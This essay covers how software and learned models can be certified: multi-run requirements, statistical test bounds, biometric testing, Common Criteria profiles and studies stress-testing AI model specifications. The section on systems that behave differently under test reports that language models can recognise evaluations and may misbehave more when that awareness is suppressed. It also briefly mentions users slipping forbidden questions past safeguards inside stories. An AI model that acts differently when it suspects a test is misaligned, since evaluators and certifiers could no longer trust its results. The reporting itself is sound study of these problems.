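All the faults described so far produce at least one wrong output, even if the tester cannot identify it. A system can also break a requirement when each of its outputs is acceptable by itself.

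Suppose a lender's specification requires software to approve applicants with high credit scores and reject those with low ones. For borderline applicants, the software may approve the loan or refer the case to a member of staff. Referral delays the decision by weeks, and some applicants give up. Of the next 400 borderline applicants, the software approves all 200 from group A and refers all 200 from group B.

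A tester who checks these decisions one at a time finds nothing wrong, because *S(x)* contains both "approve" and "refer" for each applicant and the software chose one of them. Testing all 400 applicants, or everyone who could ever apply, would not help. A second program that approves 100 applicants from each group gets the same test results.

If the specification has no rule about groups, the lender's software conforms and the specification is at fault. But if it also requires that approval rates for borderline applicants differ between groups by no more than 5 percentage points, the software breaks that rule by a wide margin, and tests of single cases still cannot detect the violation.

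Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give a general theory of such requirements, developed for computer security. They describe each run of a system by a trace, a record of the states it passes through, and the system by the set *T* of all its traces. An ordinary property *P* is a set of permitted traces, and the system satisfies it if *T* ⊆ *P*, so each trace can be judged alone. A hyperproperty *H* is a set of permitted systems, and the system satisfies it if *T* ∈ *H*. In one of their examples, requiring the mean response time in each run to be below one second is an ordinary property, but requiring this of the mean over all runs is a hyperproperty, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

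Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) observed in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* that people testing machine learning systems often do not check whether a system's failures form a pattern. In the lender's case, even a tester who looked for a pattern would have no failures to examine.

The best reply is to test runs together. Clarkson and Schneider identify requirements whose violations can always be shown with at most *k* runs. A tester can check such a requirement by treating *k* copies of the system as one larger system and applying the usual methods to it. For example, the requirement that two applicants who differ only in their group must get the same decision has *k* = 2. The lender's tester can copy each of the 400 applications, change the group and submit both versions. If the software reads the group from the form, every pair reveals the fault.

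However, the software may not take the group as an input. If nearly all members of group B live in certain districts, it can refer everyone from those districts. Changing the group on the form then has no effect, so the software passes all 400 paired tests even though its approval rates for the two groups remain 100% and close to 0%. The tester has to compare the rates to detect this.

Checking a fixed number of runs cannot prove that a system breaks a requirement on its long-run rate or average. If the mean response time must be below one second, a system that has been slow so far can still meet the requirement if enough later responses are fast. The specification therefore has to define a population, such as one year's applicants, so that the tester can estimate the rates from a sample of suitable size. It also has to define the groups to be compared. Otherwise, a tester could compare applicants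 by age, district, first language or many other characteristics, and with so many comparisons some large differences will appear by chance.

### How a permitted choice can reveal a secret

Computer security researchers have encountered another form of the lender's problem, which they call the refinement paradox. Programmers usually turn a specification into a program by refinement, settling one open choice after another until a computer can run the result. This is safe if every requirement applies to each run separately, because the specification already permitted every run that remains.

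Clarkson and Schneider give an example in which narrowing a program's permitted behaviours makes it insecure. The program holds a secret bit *h* and may output 0, 1 or *h*, with nothing determining which. The security policy says that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. The program satisfies this, since 0 and 1 are both possible whatever *h* is. If a programmer then makes the program always output *h*, each output is still one that was permitted before, but everyone who sees it learns the secret.

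The lender's software does the same thing with the applicants' groups. The specification allows a borderline applicant to be either approved or referred, and the software decides between the two by group, so anyone who sees the decision can infer the applicant's group. This can happen without any programmer intending it. Training settles a very large number of open choices at once, some of them through the random seed, and a choice can end up depending on the group because the two were connected in the training data.

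Morgan (2007), in *The Shadow Knows*, proposes a stricter kind of refinement for programs. For each hidden value *h*, he tracks the set *H* of values that an observer who knows the program must still consider possible. A refinement may make *H* larger but never smaller. Suppose *h* is 0 or 1 and the specification is "choose *v* from {0, 1}", where *v* is visible. The observer learns nothing about *h* from this step, so *H* = {0, 1}. If a programmer replaces the step with "set *v* to *h*", *H* shrinks to the single value of *h*, so the replacement is not allowed.

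The method works because Morgan can see in the program's text where *h* flows into *v*. A trained model has no line of code that shows this dependence, so at present a tester usually has to look for it in the outputs.

Specification writers can also choose requirements that survive refinement. Clarkson and Schneider show that these are the ones that still hold whenever some of a system's possible runs are removed. The paired requirement for the lender is one of them, because if no two runs treat matched applicants differently, removing runs cannot create two that do. The requirement on approval rates can fail after refinement. A system that tosses a coin for every borderline applicant meets it in the long run, but removing some of that system's possible runs yields the lender's software, which does not. The paired requirement is safer in this respect, but it also forbids the coin toss, which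 many people would consider fair.

### Systems that behave differently under test

Everything above assumes that a system behaves the same way after the test as during it. Volkswagen's diesel cars violated this assumption. In the laboratory emissions test, a car stands on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. Software in the cars detected these conditions and turned the emission controls fully on, but turned them down on the road. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and Volkswagen said that about 11 million vehicles worldwide contained the software.

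A larger laboratory suite would not have caught this. Let *f(x, c)* be what the system does with input *x* under conditions *c*, which are either "test" or "use". A laboratory observes only *f(x, test)*. Drawing a conclusion about *f(x, use)* requires assuming that it equals *f(x, test)*, and no number of laboratory results can support that assumption.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by putting portable equipment into three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads, where the two Volkswagens emitted between 5 and 35 times the limit. The European Union has since added road tests to its approval procedure. A test must have fixed conditions to give every laboratory the same result, but this makes it easy for a car's software to recognise. Road tests are harder to recognise because traffic, weather and hills vary, but this variation also makes them harder to repeat.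 At first, the rules let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, partly to allow for measurement error.

People at Volkswagen wrote the software that recognised the test, but language models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from ordinary use, and asked them which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models, scored 0.83, which means that, given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison score was 0.92.

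There is also some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor, its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be in a test. The model may also have suspected tests without mentioning them. When the company's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. In early 2026, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, examined a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model mentioned the possibility of a test so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. For a certifier, this is worse than a failed test, because the results support neither granting nor refusing a certificate.

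The best reply is the one that worked for cars, which is to test the system where people use it, without announcing the test. The hospital can do this quite easily by mixing recordings with known doses into an ordinary day's dictation. If a language model sends messages or changes files, an evaluator cannot let it do harm to see whether it would, and has to build an imitation of the real setting, which the model may recognise. Certifiers can also check samples of what the model does for real users, but they then need the users' permission to read the samples and an oracle to judge them.

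### Which premises of the decoder argument fail

The case for trusting a tested video decoder assumed a reference output for every input, test writers who know the structure of the task, and a maker who follows the same specification in good faith. The first assumption fails for SWE-bench, the dictation test and the lender. SWE-bench has a reference solution for each problem, but many other solutions are also correct, so a tester who requires the reference's details rejects good work. The dictation tester has no reference for most recordings and can only compare the software's outputs with one another. The lender's rule leaves a choice in some decisions, so the approval rates can go wrong even when every decision is permitted. If the rule gave one correct decision for every applicant, it would also fix the approval rates, and tests of single cases would be enough.

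The lender's tester cannot rely on the second premise either. A tester working from the rule would see borderline applicants as one class and try a few of them, as a codec tester tries a stream for each coding tool. But the software treats these applicants differently depending on their group or district, and nothing in the rule indicates this.

Volkswagen broke the third premise by acting in bad faith. The premise can also fail when the developer is honest, because a language model can learn in training to distinguish tests from ordinary use, even if that distinction appears in no text the developer or the tester has read. A decoder that behaved differently under test would be fairly easy to expose by comparing its output on a new film with that of the reference software, but checking a recogniser on a new recording requires someone to listen to the recording.

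## What statistical testing of a trained model can certify

The strongest case for certifying a trained model itself, rather than its specification or the process that produced it, rests on random sampling. A hospital that uses transcription software, for example, can estimate how often the software gets a dose wrong by having someone check a random sample of transcripts against the recordings. Drug regulators reason similarly when they approve a medicine after trials on a few thousand patients.

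### The argument for testing the finished model

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, make that case. Their argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can work out from the training data and the training program how a model with millions of weights will behave.
2. A random sample of the inputs that the model will meet in use shows, on average, how often it will fail on the others, provided that no information about the sample reached the training.
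3. A risk analysis can determine how often the model may fail.
4. A statistical test can show, with a stated confidence, that the model fails less often than that.

They conclude that an assessor should test the finished model on independent random samples and treat every other check as secondary. For a kitchen knife, the assessor would estimate the probability that it fails to cut a vegetable while someone prepares a meal in a private European household. That probability would probably be different in a commercial kitchen or a household in China.

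Statistical testing of a trained model suits underdetermined specifications well. When fifty image classifiers differ only in their random seed, the assessor tests the one on sale, and the behaviour of the other 49 doesn't matter. The assessor also doesn't have to approve the training data. Nessler and colleagues call it a fallacy that representative training data guarantees a fair model, because training examples do not all influence the result equally.

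*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit scheme that TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, has built on these ideas. The developer defines the application domain in three parts: how inputs arise in use, what technical requirements they must meet (such as a camera's resolution), and how to draw a random sample of them. The sampling procedure should let an outsider repeat the test.

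The company that employs Doms sells these audits, so it has a financial interest in the argument. But Schweighofer and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme is not accredited, and they call it an illusion that performance tests alone could settle how good or risky a system is. Their auditors therefore also examine how the developer collected data, trained the model and monitors it after sale.

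### How many tests an error limit needs

Let *p* be the probability that the model fails on a randomly drawn input. If the draws are independent, the model passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean run would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

To show with 95% confidence that a model gets at most one dose in 10,000 wrong, a tester needs about 30,000 recordings without a single wrong dose. If checking a recording takes a minute, checking them all takes 500 hours. The 95% confidence means that a model whose true failure rate is above the limit has less than a 5% chance of passing the test.

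Good models can fail this test too. A model that gets one dose in 30,000 wrong is three times better than required, but has only a 37% chance of passing without an error. To have a 90% chance, it would need to be about thirty times better than required. A tester can instead plan to allow one failure, which raises the bound to about 4.7/*n* and the number of recordings to about 47,000. The tester must decide this before testing starts, because adding recordings whenever one goes wrong gives bad models extra chances to pass.

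Certifying a looser limit takes far fewer tests. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a classifier that must be right in more than 90% of cases and gets 94% of its test cases right. With 100 test cases, a model that was right only 90% of the time would do at least this well with a probability of 11.7%, so the evidence is too weak. With 200 test cases, the probability is 3.2% and the classifier passes.

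### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft software has to meet much stricter limits. For a system that runs continuously, the rule's upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of failure-free hours. To show that the system fails at most once in a billion hours, a tester would need about three billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it first failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years. They add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

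Engineers could try to save time by repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.0008 after the sixth. If this trend continued, engineers would need to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Systems that receive inputs rarely are easier to test. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each test in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. But the tester must also check whether each answer is correct, as Butler and Finelli note, and for a speech recogniser, checking an answer takes far longer than producing it.

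Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered whether other evidence could make up for the missing tests. They found that combining tests with knowledge of the system's structure and of good engineering practice would seem to support stronger claims, but not strong enough ones.

Later work tried to use prior evidence more effectively. Suppose that proofs and reviews have convinced an assessor that a program has no faults at all with probability *q*. After *n* clean tests, the probability that it fails on the next input is at most about

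(1 − *q*) / (*q* × 2.718 × *n*).

The reason is that the tests would probably have revealed a fault that often causes failures, and a fault that rarely does is unlikely to cause one next time. With *q* = 0.9 and 30,000 clean tests, the bound is about one in 730,000, compared with one in 10,000 from the tests alone. The stronger bound depends on the 0.9, and *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) discusses how to assess such a probability.

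This approach helps little with learned systems. A speech recogniser that gets five words in a hundred wrong certainly has faults, so *q* is zero and the formula gives no useful bound. An assessor may have good reasons to expect a low error rate from a new recogniser, but hardly any reason to expect it to make no errors at all.

Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, questions the reliability target because a software failure need not cause an accident. If pilots or a backup system prevent 99 accidents out of 100, the software can fail a hundred times as often for the same accident rate, and 30 million failure-free hours are enough evidence. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would accumulate those hours in two years, but it would be carrying passengers during that time.

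According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its strictest safety level, but another part of the standard acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, warns against giving up on measuring reliability altogether. He expects standards not to require measurement because it isn't practical for every system, so developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk where measurement would have been possible.

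### Testing until something passes

A 5% risk of certifying a bad model applies to one attempt. Suppose that a developer has trained 50 models, none of them good enough, and that each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck. The probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

The developer can submit that model's result, and the certificate will truthfully state that the model passed a test at the 5% level. This can happen without cheating, because developers routinely adjust a model and try again.

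An assessor who knows about all 50 attempts can correct for them by testing each model at a level of 0.05/50 = 0.001, which keeps the overall risk below 5%. Each model then needs about 69,000 clean recordings, instead of 30,000, to show that it meets the limit of one wrong dose in 10,000. If the developer mentions only the last attempt, the assessor can't make this correction.

The figure of 92% is most accurate if each model is tested on a fresh sample. On a shared sample, models with similar weaknesses tend to pass or fail together, which makes a lucky pass somewhat less likely. But reusing a sample causes a more serious problem, because the developer can learn from it. He can add the recordings the model got wrong to the training data and repeat this until the model transcribes the whole sample correctly, without getting any better at transcribing the recordings doctors will make next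 year.

Nessler and colleagues reject fixed test sets for certification, though researchers use them to compare training methods. They want the assessor to draw the sample after training has ended, and they count it as a leak even if an engineer only had the test cases in mind when designing the model.

Leaks can also be accidental. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its developers randomly split 112,120 images of 30,805 patients into a set for training the model and a set for checking it. Some patients had images in both sets, so the model could score better by recognising patients. When the developers later kept each patient's images in a single set, the model did worse.

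In the cleanest arrangement, the developer chooses a model using their own data and freezes its weights, and the assessor then tests that model once, on recordings new to both the developer and the model.

### Fingerprints and faces

Biometric sign-in shows that such a scheme can work in practice. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops passwordless sign-in methods, certifies fingerprint and face recognition in phones and similar devices. Accredited laboratories test the products on volunteers. The ISO/IEC 19795 standards cover how to measure and report biometric performance.

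A laboratory has to limit the rates of both false accepts, which let a stranger in, and false rejects, which keep the owner out. If it limited only false accepts, a phone that rejected everyone would pass. The software computes how similar two faces are and accepts those above a threshold, so its maker can lower either error rate by moving the threshold, but this raises the other.

The laboratory always knows the right answer, because it knows whose face is in front of the camera. It also gets many comparisons from few people. Comparing each of 246 volunteers with all the others gives 246 × 245 / 2 = 30,135 pairs. If the software accepts none of them, the 3/*n* rule seems to show that it accepts strangers in at most one in 10,000 comparisons.

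However, the pairs are not independent, because each volunteer appears in 245 of them. Somebody with an unusually common-looking face could cause many false accepts, and a group that happens to include no such person makes the software look safer than it is. The true bound is therefore weaker than 3/*n*, and a statistician has to treat people rather than pairs as the units of the sample.

For more frequent errors, biometric testers use a rule of thumb called the rule of 30. After 30 errors, they can be about 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed rate. The standard deviation of the error count is about √30, or 5.5, and a 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the count, which is about 9 errors, or 30% of 30. If a phone rejects its owner in 30 of 1,000 independent attempts, the true rate is probably between 2.1% and 3.9%.

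Hospitals face the same dependence between tests. If 30,000 recordings come from only ten doctors, a recogniser that copes with those ten accents may still fail on an eleventh. When each doctor supplies *m* recordings and failures on the same doctor's recordings have a correlation of *ρ*, a sample of *n* recordings is worth about as much as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Even with a correlation of only 0.01, the 30,000 recordings are worth about 970.

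Comparing volunteers at random also does not measure how often a thief could succeed by holding up a photograph of the owner or copying the owner's fingerprint. FIDO's laboratories test such attacks separately, using fakes they make themselves. The results depend on the laboratory's skill at making fakes, and there is no population of future attacks to sample at random.

### Whether the sample matches later use

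A test on volunteers or recordings is informative only if they resemble the people and recordings the product will be used on. Schweighofer and colleagues report audits in which the test data was not representative. Some developers had trained and tested a system only on data from the German-speaking countries, although they intended it for all of Europe. Others had simulated difficult operating conditions with image filters instead of taking photographs under those conditions.

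No formula can define the population of all future dictations, so the developer has to describe it in words, and readers may interpret the description differently. Schweighofer and colleagues propose to settle such disputes by asking how an average informed user would understand the description, as courts do with product labels. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes a more formal method, in which engineers assign probabilities to the operating conditions. This makes sampling easier, but somebody still has to check that the probabilities match real conditions.

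Conditions also change after the test. Let *d* be the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and the new conditions give to any set of inputs. Schweighofer and colleagues cite a theorem that the change in the error rate satisfies

|new error rate − old error rate| ≤ *d*.

If a recogniser had an error rate of 2%, and 10% of recordings now come from a new ward where doctors speak through masks, *d* is at most 0.1 and the error rate is at most 12%. This bound is weak because it allows for the software getting every recording from the new ward wrong. The bound also assumes that the right answer for each recording stays the same. If the hospital changes its rules for writing doses, the error rate can jump even though the recordings sound the same as before.

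The hospital can detect many changes by comparing new recordings with old ones, without knowing what anyone said. Somebody has to listen to a fresh sample to find out whether a change does any harm. Even then, the result applies to ordinary use only if the software doesn't behave differently when it detects a test.

### Who sets the limit

Nessler and colleagues want the limit to come from a risk analysis. For example, a hospital with 100,000 dictated doses a year might accept at most one injured patient in ten years, or one per million doses. If nurses and pharmacists catch 99 out of 100 wrong doses, the software may get one dose in 10,000 wrong, and the assessor needs 30,000 test recordings without an error.

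*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) similarly derives requirements for a learned component from a safety objective for the whole system. It treats the component's failures as random, and justifies this simplification by arguing that the requirements only set the worst tolerable behaviour. It argues that independence matters later, when a tester checks whether the component meets the requirements.

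The calculation is simple, but its inputs are open to dispute. If tired nurses catch only 90 wrong doses out of 100, the limit becomes ten times stricter and the assessor needs 300,000 recordings. Someone also has to decide that one injury in ten years is acceptable. Schweighofer and colleagues would let the strictness of the test for critical requirements depend on how much residual risk the developers are willing to bear. For dictation software, patients bear most of that risk, so leaving the decision to the developers is hard to justify.

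A system can also score well on average while failing on one group. Schweighofer and colleagues describe software that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. In a simple random sample, the software can score 80% by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If the assessor instead draws equal numbers of each colour, the software must judge at least 60% of the red parts correctly to score 80%.

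A separate limit for each colour is safer still, but requires more data. If ten groups of patients each need 30,000 clean recordings, the assessor needs 300,000. If the model must pass all ten tests, the assessor need not correct for multiple testing, because a model that is inadequate for any one group still has at most a 5% chance of passing that group's test. However, a good model is more likely to fail at least one test. If it has a 90% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it has only a 35% chance of passing all ten. The assessor can also set limits only for groups that somebody has thought of.

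### Models without a fixed purpose

The owner of a scratch detector knows what it will look at, but people ask a general-purpose language model for computer code, poems, medical advice and much else, and nobody has agreed on the proportions. If a model answers 99% of programming questions correctly but only 80% of medical ones, it scores 97.1% on a test with nine programming questions for every medical one, and 89.5% on a test with equal numbers. Two assessors could report these different scores and both have sampled correctly, because each chose a different mix of questions to sample from.

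Nessler and colleagues suggest a narrower domain, the typical first prompts that people give an assistant. An assessor can sample such prompts and measure how often the answers are wrong or discriminatory. But users who don't like an answer rephrase the question, and some search for answers the developer wanted to prevent, for instance by putting a forbidden question in a story. If one typical prompt in a million produced a dangerous answer, a test of 30,000 random prompts would have a 97% chance of finding none, while a determined user might find one within an afternoon.

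A developer can make part of this problem testable by narrowing the requirement. Nessler and colleagues propose requiring that an assistant not produce unethical content that the user didn't ask for. This excludes cases where the user tries to provoke such content, so random sampling can measure how often the model violates the requirement.

The other option is to certify an application instead of the general model. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) argues that an assessor can judge an application only after someone has defined its task and domain. Defining them is often difficult. For example, it may be unclear whether software that detects people in pictures should detect someone who is fully visible but more than a hundred metres away.

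TÜV AUSTRIA began its scheme with models trained on labelled examples because, according to its page *Trusted AI*, these address clearly defined problems. Schweighofer and colleagues leave general-purpose models to future work. A hospital could therefore get a meaningful test of dictation software built on a language model, but the result would not apply when a doctor asks the same model for a diagnosis.

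### Proofs about a network

Formal verification proves, without sampling, that a network has some property for every input in a given range. *Machine Learning Certification*, an article from RBC Borealis, a bank's research institute, describes such a certificate as a sentence with three blanks, for the property, a threshold and the range of inputs.

One example replaces the network with the formula *y* = *x*². The property is that a small change in the input should not change the output much: if *x* is within 0.3 of 1, then *y* should be too. This is false, since *x* = 1.2 gives *y* = 1.44. For a real network, one method turns the network and the property into logical constraints and searches for a counterexample. If the search finishes without finding one, none exists, but in the worst case the search time grows exponentially. Faster methods calculate a range that is certain to contain every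 possible output, but this range may be too wide to prove a property that the network has.

A successful proof covers every input in the range, but the property proved is usually narrow. For instance, a proof that slight noise never changes a speech recogniser's transcript of one recording doesn't show that the transcript is right.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a statistical test for networks whose weights an assessor can't access. The assessor makes small random changes to inputs and estimates how often the network then fails, with a stated statistical error. The estimate applies only to the chosen kind of change.

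Proofs are most useful where engineers can write the whole requirement as a formula, as JPEG AI's designers could when showing that no sum in the entropy network would overflow. For dictation, engineers would need a formula that gives the right dose for every possible recording, which would make a trained recogniser unnecessary.

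## Certifying the specification

A statistical test can show that dictation software gets at most one dose in 10,000 wrong, but not that this limit is strict enough or that doses are the only thing that needs a limit. Those questions concern the specification, which an independent body can examine separately from the software. The body then issues a certificate for the specification, confirming that it meets stated requirements for such documents.

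### A certificate for a text

Computer security has a well-developed scheme of this kind. The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, distinguish two kinds of specification. A protection profile sets requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls. A security target sets them for one product.

Eurosmart's *Security IC Platform Protection Profile* (2025), for example, is a draft update of a profile for security chips, the kind found in bank cards. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security certified the original profile under a reference number from 2014. The draft's developers include Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics, which sell competing chips. The profile's certificate doesn't cover any of their products.

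Evaluators can examine the profile first (the standard calls these checks class APE), then a product's security target (class ASE), and only then the product. A maker may write a security target without using a profile, but a product can pass only if its security target has passed.

### From threats to requirements

Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) lists the checks for a specification, which it calls a protection profile. The profile must begin with the security problem, and each threat must name an attacker, an asset and a harmful action. A hypothetical profile for bank cards could not list a threat simply as "theft", but it could list "a thief with a stolen card withdraws money from the owner's account".

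The profile then states objectives, such as "a thief who does not know the PIN has at most one chance in 1,000 of using the card". Evaluators check that every threat has objectives that remove it or reduce it sufficiently, and that every objective serves a purpose. The profile must include a rationale justifying each of these links. A table matching objectives to threats is not enough, although in simple cases a single sentence will do.

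Requirements follow from the objectives in the same way. Evaluators check that the authors have defined their terms and that no two requirements conflict. In one of the methodology's examples, a product must delete information it no longer needs but also be able to return to an earlier state. These requirements conflict if returning to the earlier state requires the deleted information.

Most requirements come from a catalogue in the standard. If authors add their own, evaluators must be able to demonstrate whether a product meets them. According to the methodology, no formal method can prove that a requirement is measurable and objective, and evaluators should use the catalogue as a model.

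A profile may contain blanks for makers to fill in, so it can be underdetermined on purpose. Evaluators have to confirm that the product would still achieve the objective "for every conceivable completion". Let *C* be the set of ways to fill in the blanks, and *R(c)* the requirements after a maker has chosen *c*. The condition is

*R(c)* ⟹ the objective, for every *c* in *C*.

Suppose the bank-card profile requires that "the card locks after [number] wrong PINs". There are 10,000 four-digit PINs, so if owners' PINs are random, a thief with *n* guesses succeeds with probability *n*/10,000. A maker could write 5,000 in the blank, so the profile fails. If the profile restricts the number to between 3 and 10, the probability is at most one in 1,000, and the profile passes.

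Evaluators apply similar checks to the security target and compare it with any profile it claims to follow. The target may add to the profile's requirements for the product, but it may not transfer any of them to the product's surroundings. For example, a card maker could not drop the lock and assume that shops will check every customer's identity. Evaluators may also test the product, examine its design and inspect the place where it is developed.

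### What the certificate leaves open

A certificate for a profile supports the claim that a product counters the listed threats if it meets the requirements and the assumptions about its surroundings hold. The only evidence for this claim is the profile itself, so the certificate doesn't show that any product meets the requirements, or even that anybody could build one that does.

The list of threats may also be incomplete. The Common Criteria treat the security problem as "axiomatic" and leave the authors to derive it, but note that the usefulness of an evaluation depends strongly on how well they do this. If the bank-card profile omits thieves who watch an owner type the PIN, cards that meet the profile can still be easy to misuse, even if its rationale is flawless.

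Evaluators also take the assumptions as true, for instance that users will not write down their passwords. The evaluation may still show that an assumption is unrealistic. Buyers have to check whether the assumptions hold for them and whether the listed threats are the ones they face. A profile omits whatever doesn't affect security, so a card that doesn't fit into any cash machine could still meet it.

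### Five criteria for learned systems

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists "specifiability" among seven main challenges for certifying learned systems. The checks on protection profiles suggest five criteria for a learned system's specification. The faulty clauses in the table come from an invented specification for dictation software.

| Criterion | What an evaluator asks | Clause that fails |
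|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Could one system meet every clause? | "Print every word spoken. Never print a patient's name." |
| Coverage | Do the clauses deal with every kind of input in the application domain and every known harm? | No clause on recordings with two speakers |
| Testability | Would two competent assessors reach the same verdict? | "Transcripts shall be clear." |
| Marked openness | Can a reader see which choices the maker has? | "Write doses in milligrams", with nothing about a leading zero |
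| Reasons | Why is each permitted choice acceptable? | "Write .5 mg or 0.5 mg", with no reason |

An evaluator cannot always establish that a specification is consistent by checking one input at a time. Suppose a lender's specification requires software to approve everyone with a credit score of at least 600 and reject everyone else. It also requires approval rates for two groups to differ by at most 5 percentage points. Every applicant has exactly one permitted decision, but if 60% of one group and 40% of the other score at least 600, the rates differ by 20 points and no program can conform. The same specification would be consistent if the groups had similar scores, so its certificate has to name the population.

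Checking a specification's coverage and testability requires people who know the application. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Verification of the learned model*, note that turning requirements into tests takes this knowledge because part of the intent is implicit. They also want verification to cover all requirements and operating conditions. For dictation software, an evaluator could ask nurses which errors have harmed patients and check whether the specification has a clause that deals with each.

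The last two criteria matter most for an underdetermined specification. To meet them, the specification's writers must label each open choice, as the C standard does, and justify it, as a protection profile must justify the parts it leaves blank.

### A stress test of OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution set out how the companies' language models should behave. Developers also use such documents in training, for example by having a model criticise and revise its own answers using the principles in them.

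In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests on which principles conflict. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Language models then wrote requests that set the two values in each pair against each other, including variants in which the user favours one value. In one request, a user wants a paragraph without caveats telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs. The final collection had over 410,000 requests.

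Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered requests that each involved two values. For each request and value, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from extremely opposed to the value (0) to extremely in favour of it (6), and matched each model's answer to one of them. The study measured disagreement on a request by the standard deviation of the models' scores, using the value with the larger standard deviation. If six models score 6 and six score 3, the standard deviation is 1.5, the study's threshold for high disagreement. Most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

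The researchers then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec of April 2025. Three language models judged each answer, which failed if most of them rated it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each column below covers 1,000 requests, and the last row can be calculated from the other two.

| | Random requests from the collection | Requests that divided OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
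| At least one model fails | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All five models fail | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| Share of requests with any failure on which all five fail | 4.6% | 6.2% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that when five models give very different answers and all fail, the text is probably at fault, because at least one of those answers would usually satisfy a clear text. The rise from 1.1% to 5.1% may not support this, because failures of every kind are more common on the requests that divided the models. Among requests where at least one model failed, the share on which all five failed is nearly the same in both columns, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The figures show that disagreement predicts failures, which could also happen if the text were clear and the models were bad at following it.

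The judges' verdicts are better evidence against the text. Over 5,000 answers, pairs of judges agreed 72% of the time on average. They failed about 40% of the answers, so judges who gave verdicts at random in that proportion would agree with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Fleiss' kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the judges achieved:

κ = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42.

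Language models used as judges can disagree about whether an answer complies with a specification. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted an answer that left both out, because everything in it was true. Claude 4 Sonnet failed the same answer, because it judged that the omission violated factual accuracy. A certifier who relied on the same specification could reach either verdict. Human experts might agree more or less often than these models did.

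### SpecEval

Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested principles one at a time in *SpecEval*. They split OpenAI's Model Spec into 46 statements, Anthropic's 2023 constitution into 49, and Google's rules for Sparrow, an earlier research system, into 23. For each statement they selected 20 prompts written by GPT-4.1, then gave all 2,360 prompts to 16 models from six developers.

Ahmed and colleagues' main measure uses a specification, model and judge from the same developer. By this measure, Anthropic's models followed 81.6% of their developer's statements in the tests, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. They present this as a minimum standard, since a developer's model should at least satisfy the developer's own judge. It is undemanding, because a model and a judge from the same company may misread a statement in the same way.

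The researchers chose prompts that would draw out both good and bad answers, so these percentages do not measure how often the models break the rules in ordinary use. They also do not rank the companies, because each company's models were tested against a different text, and a vague or modest text is easier to follow.

Both studies tested editions that the companies have since replaced. Anthropic, for instance, published a much longer constitution in January 2026. Some of the conflicts may therefore be gone, and new ones may have appeared. *Mind the Gap* (2026) concludes from this line of research that when principles conflict, the person or program ranking a model's answers for training has to choose between them, so the ranking depends partly on the ranker's discretion.

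### Whether the text or the model is at fault

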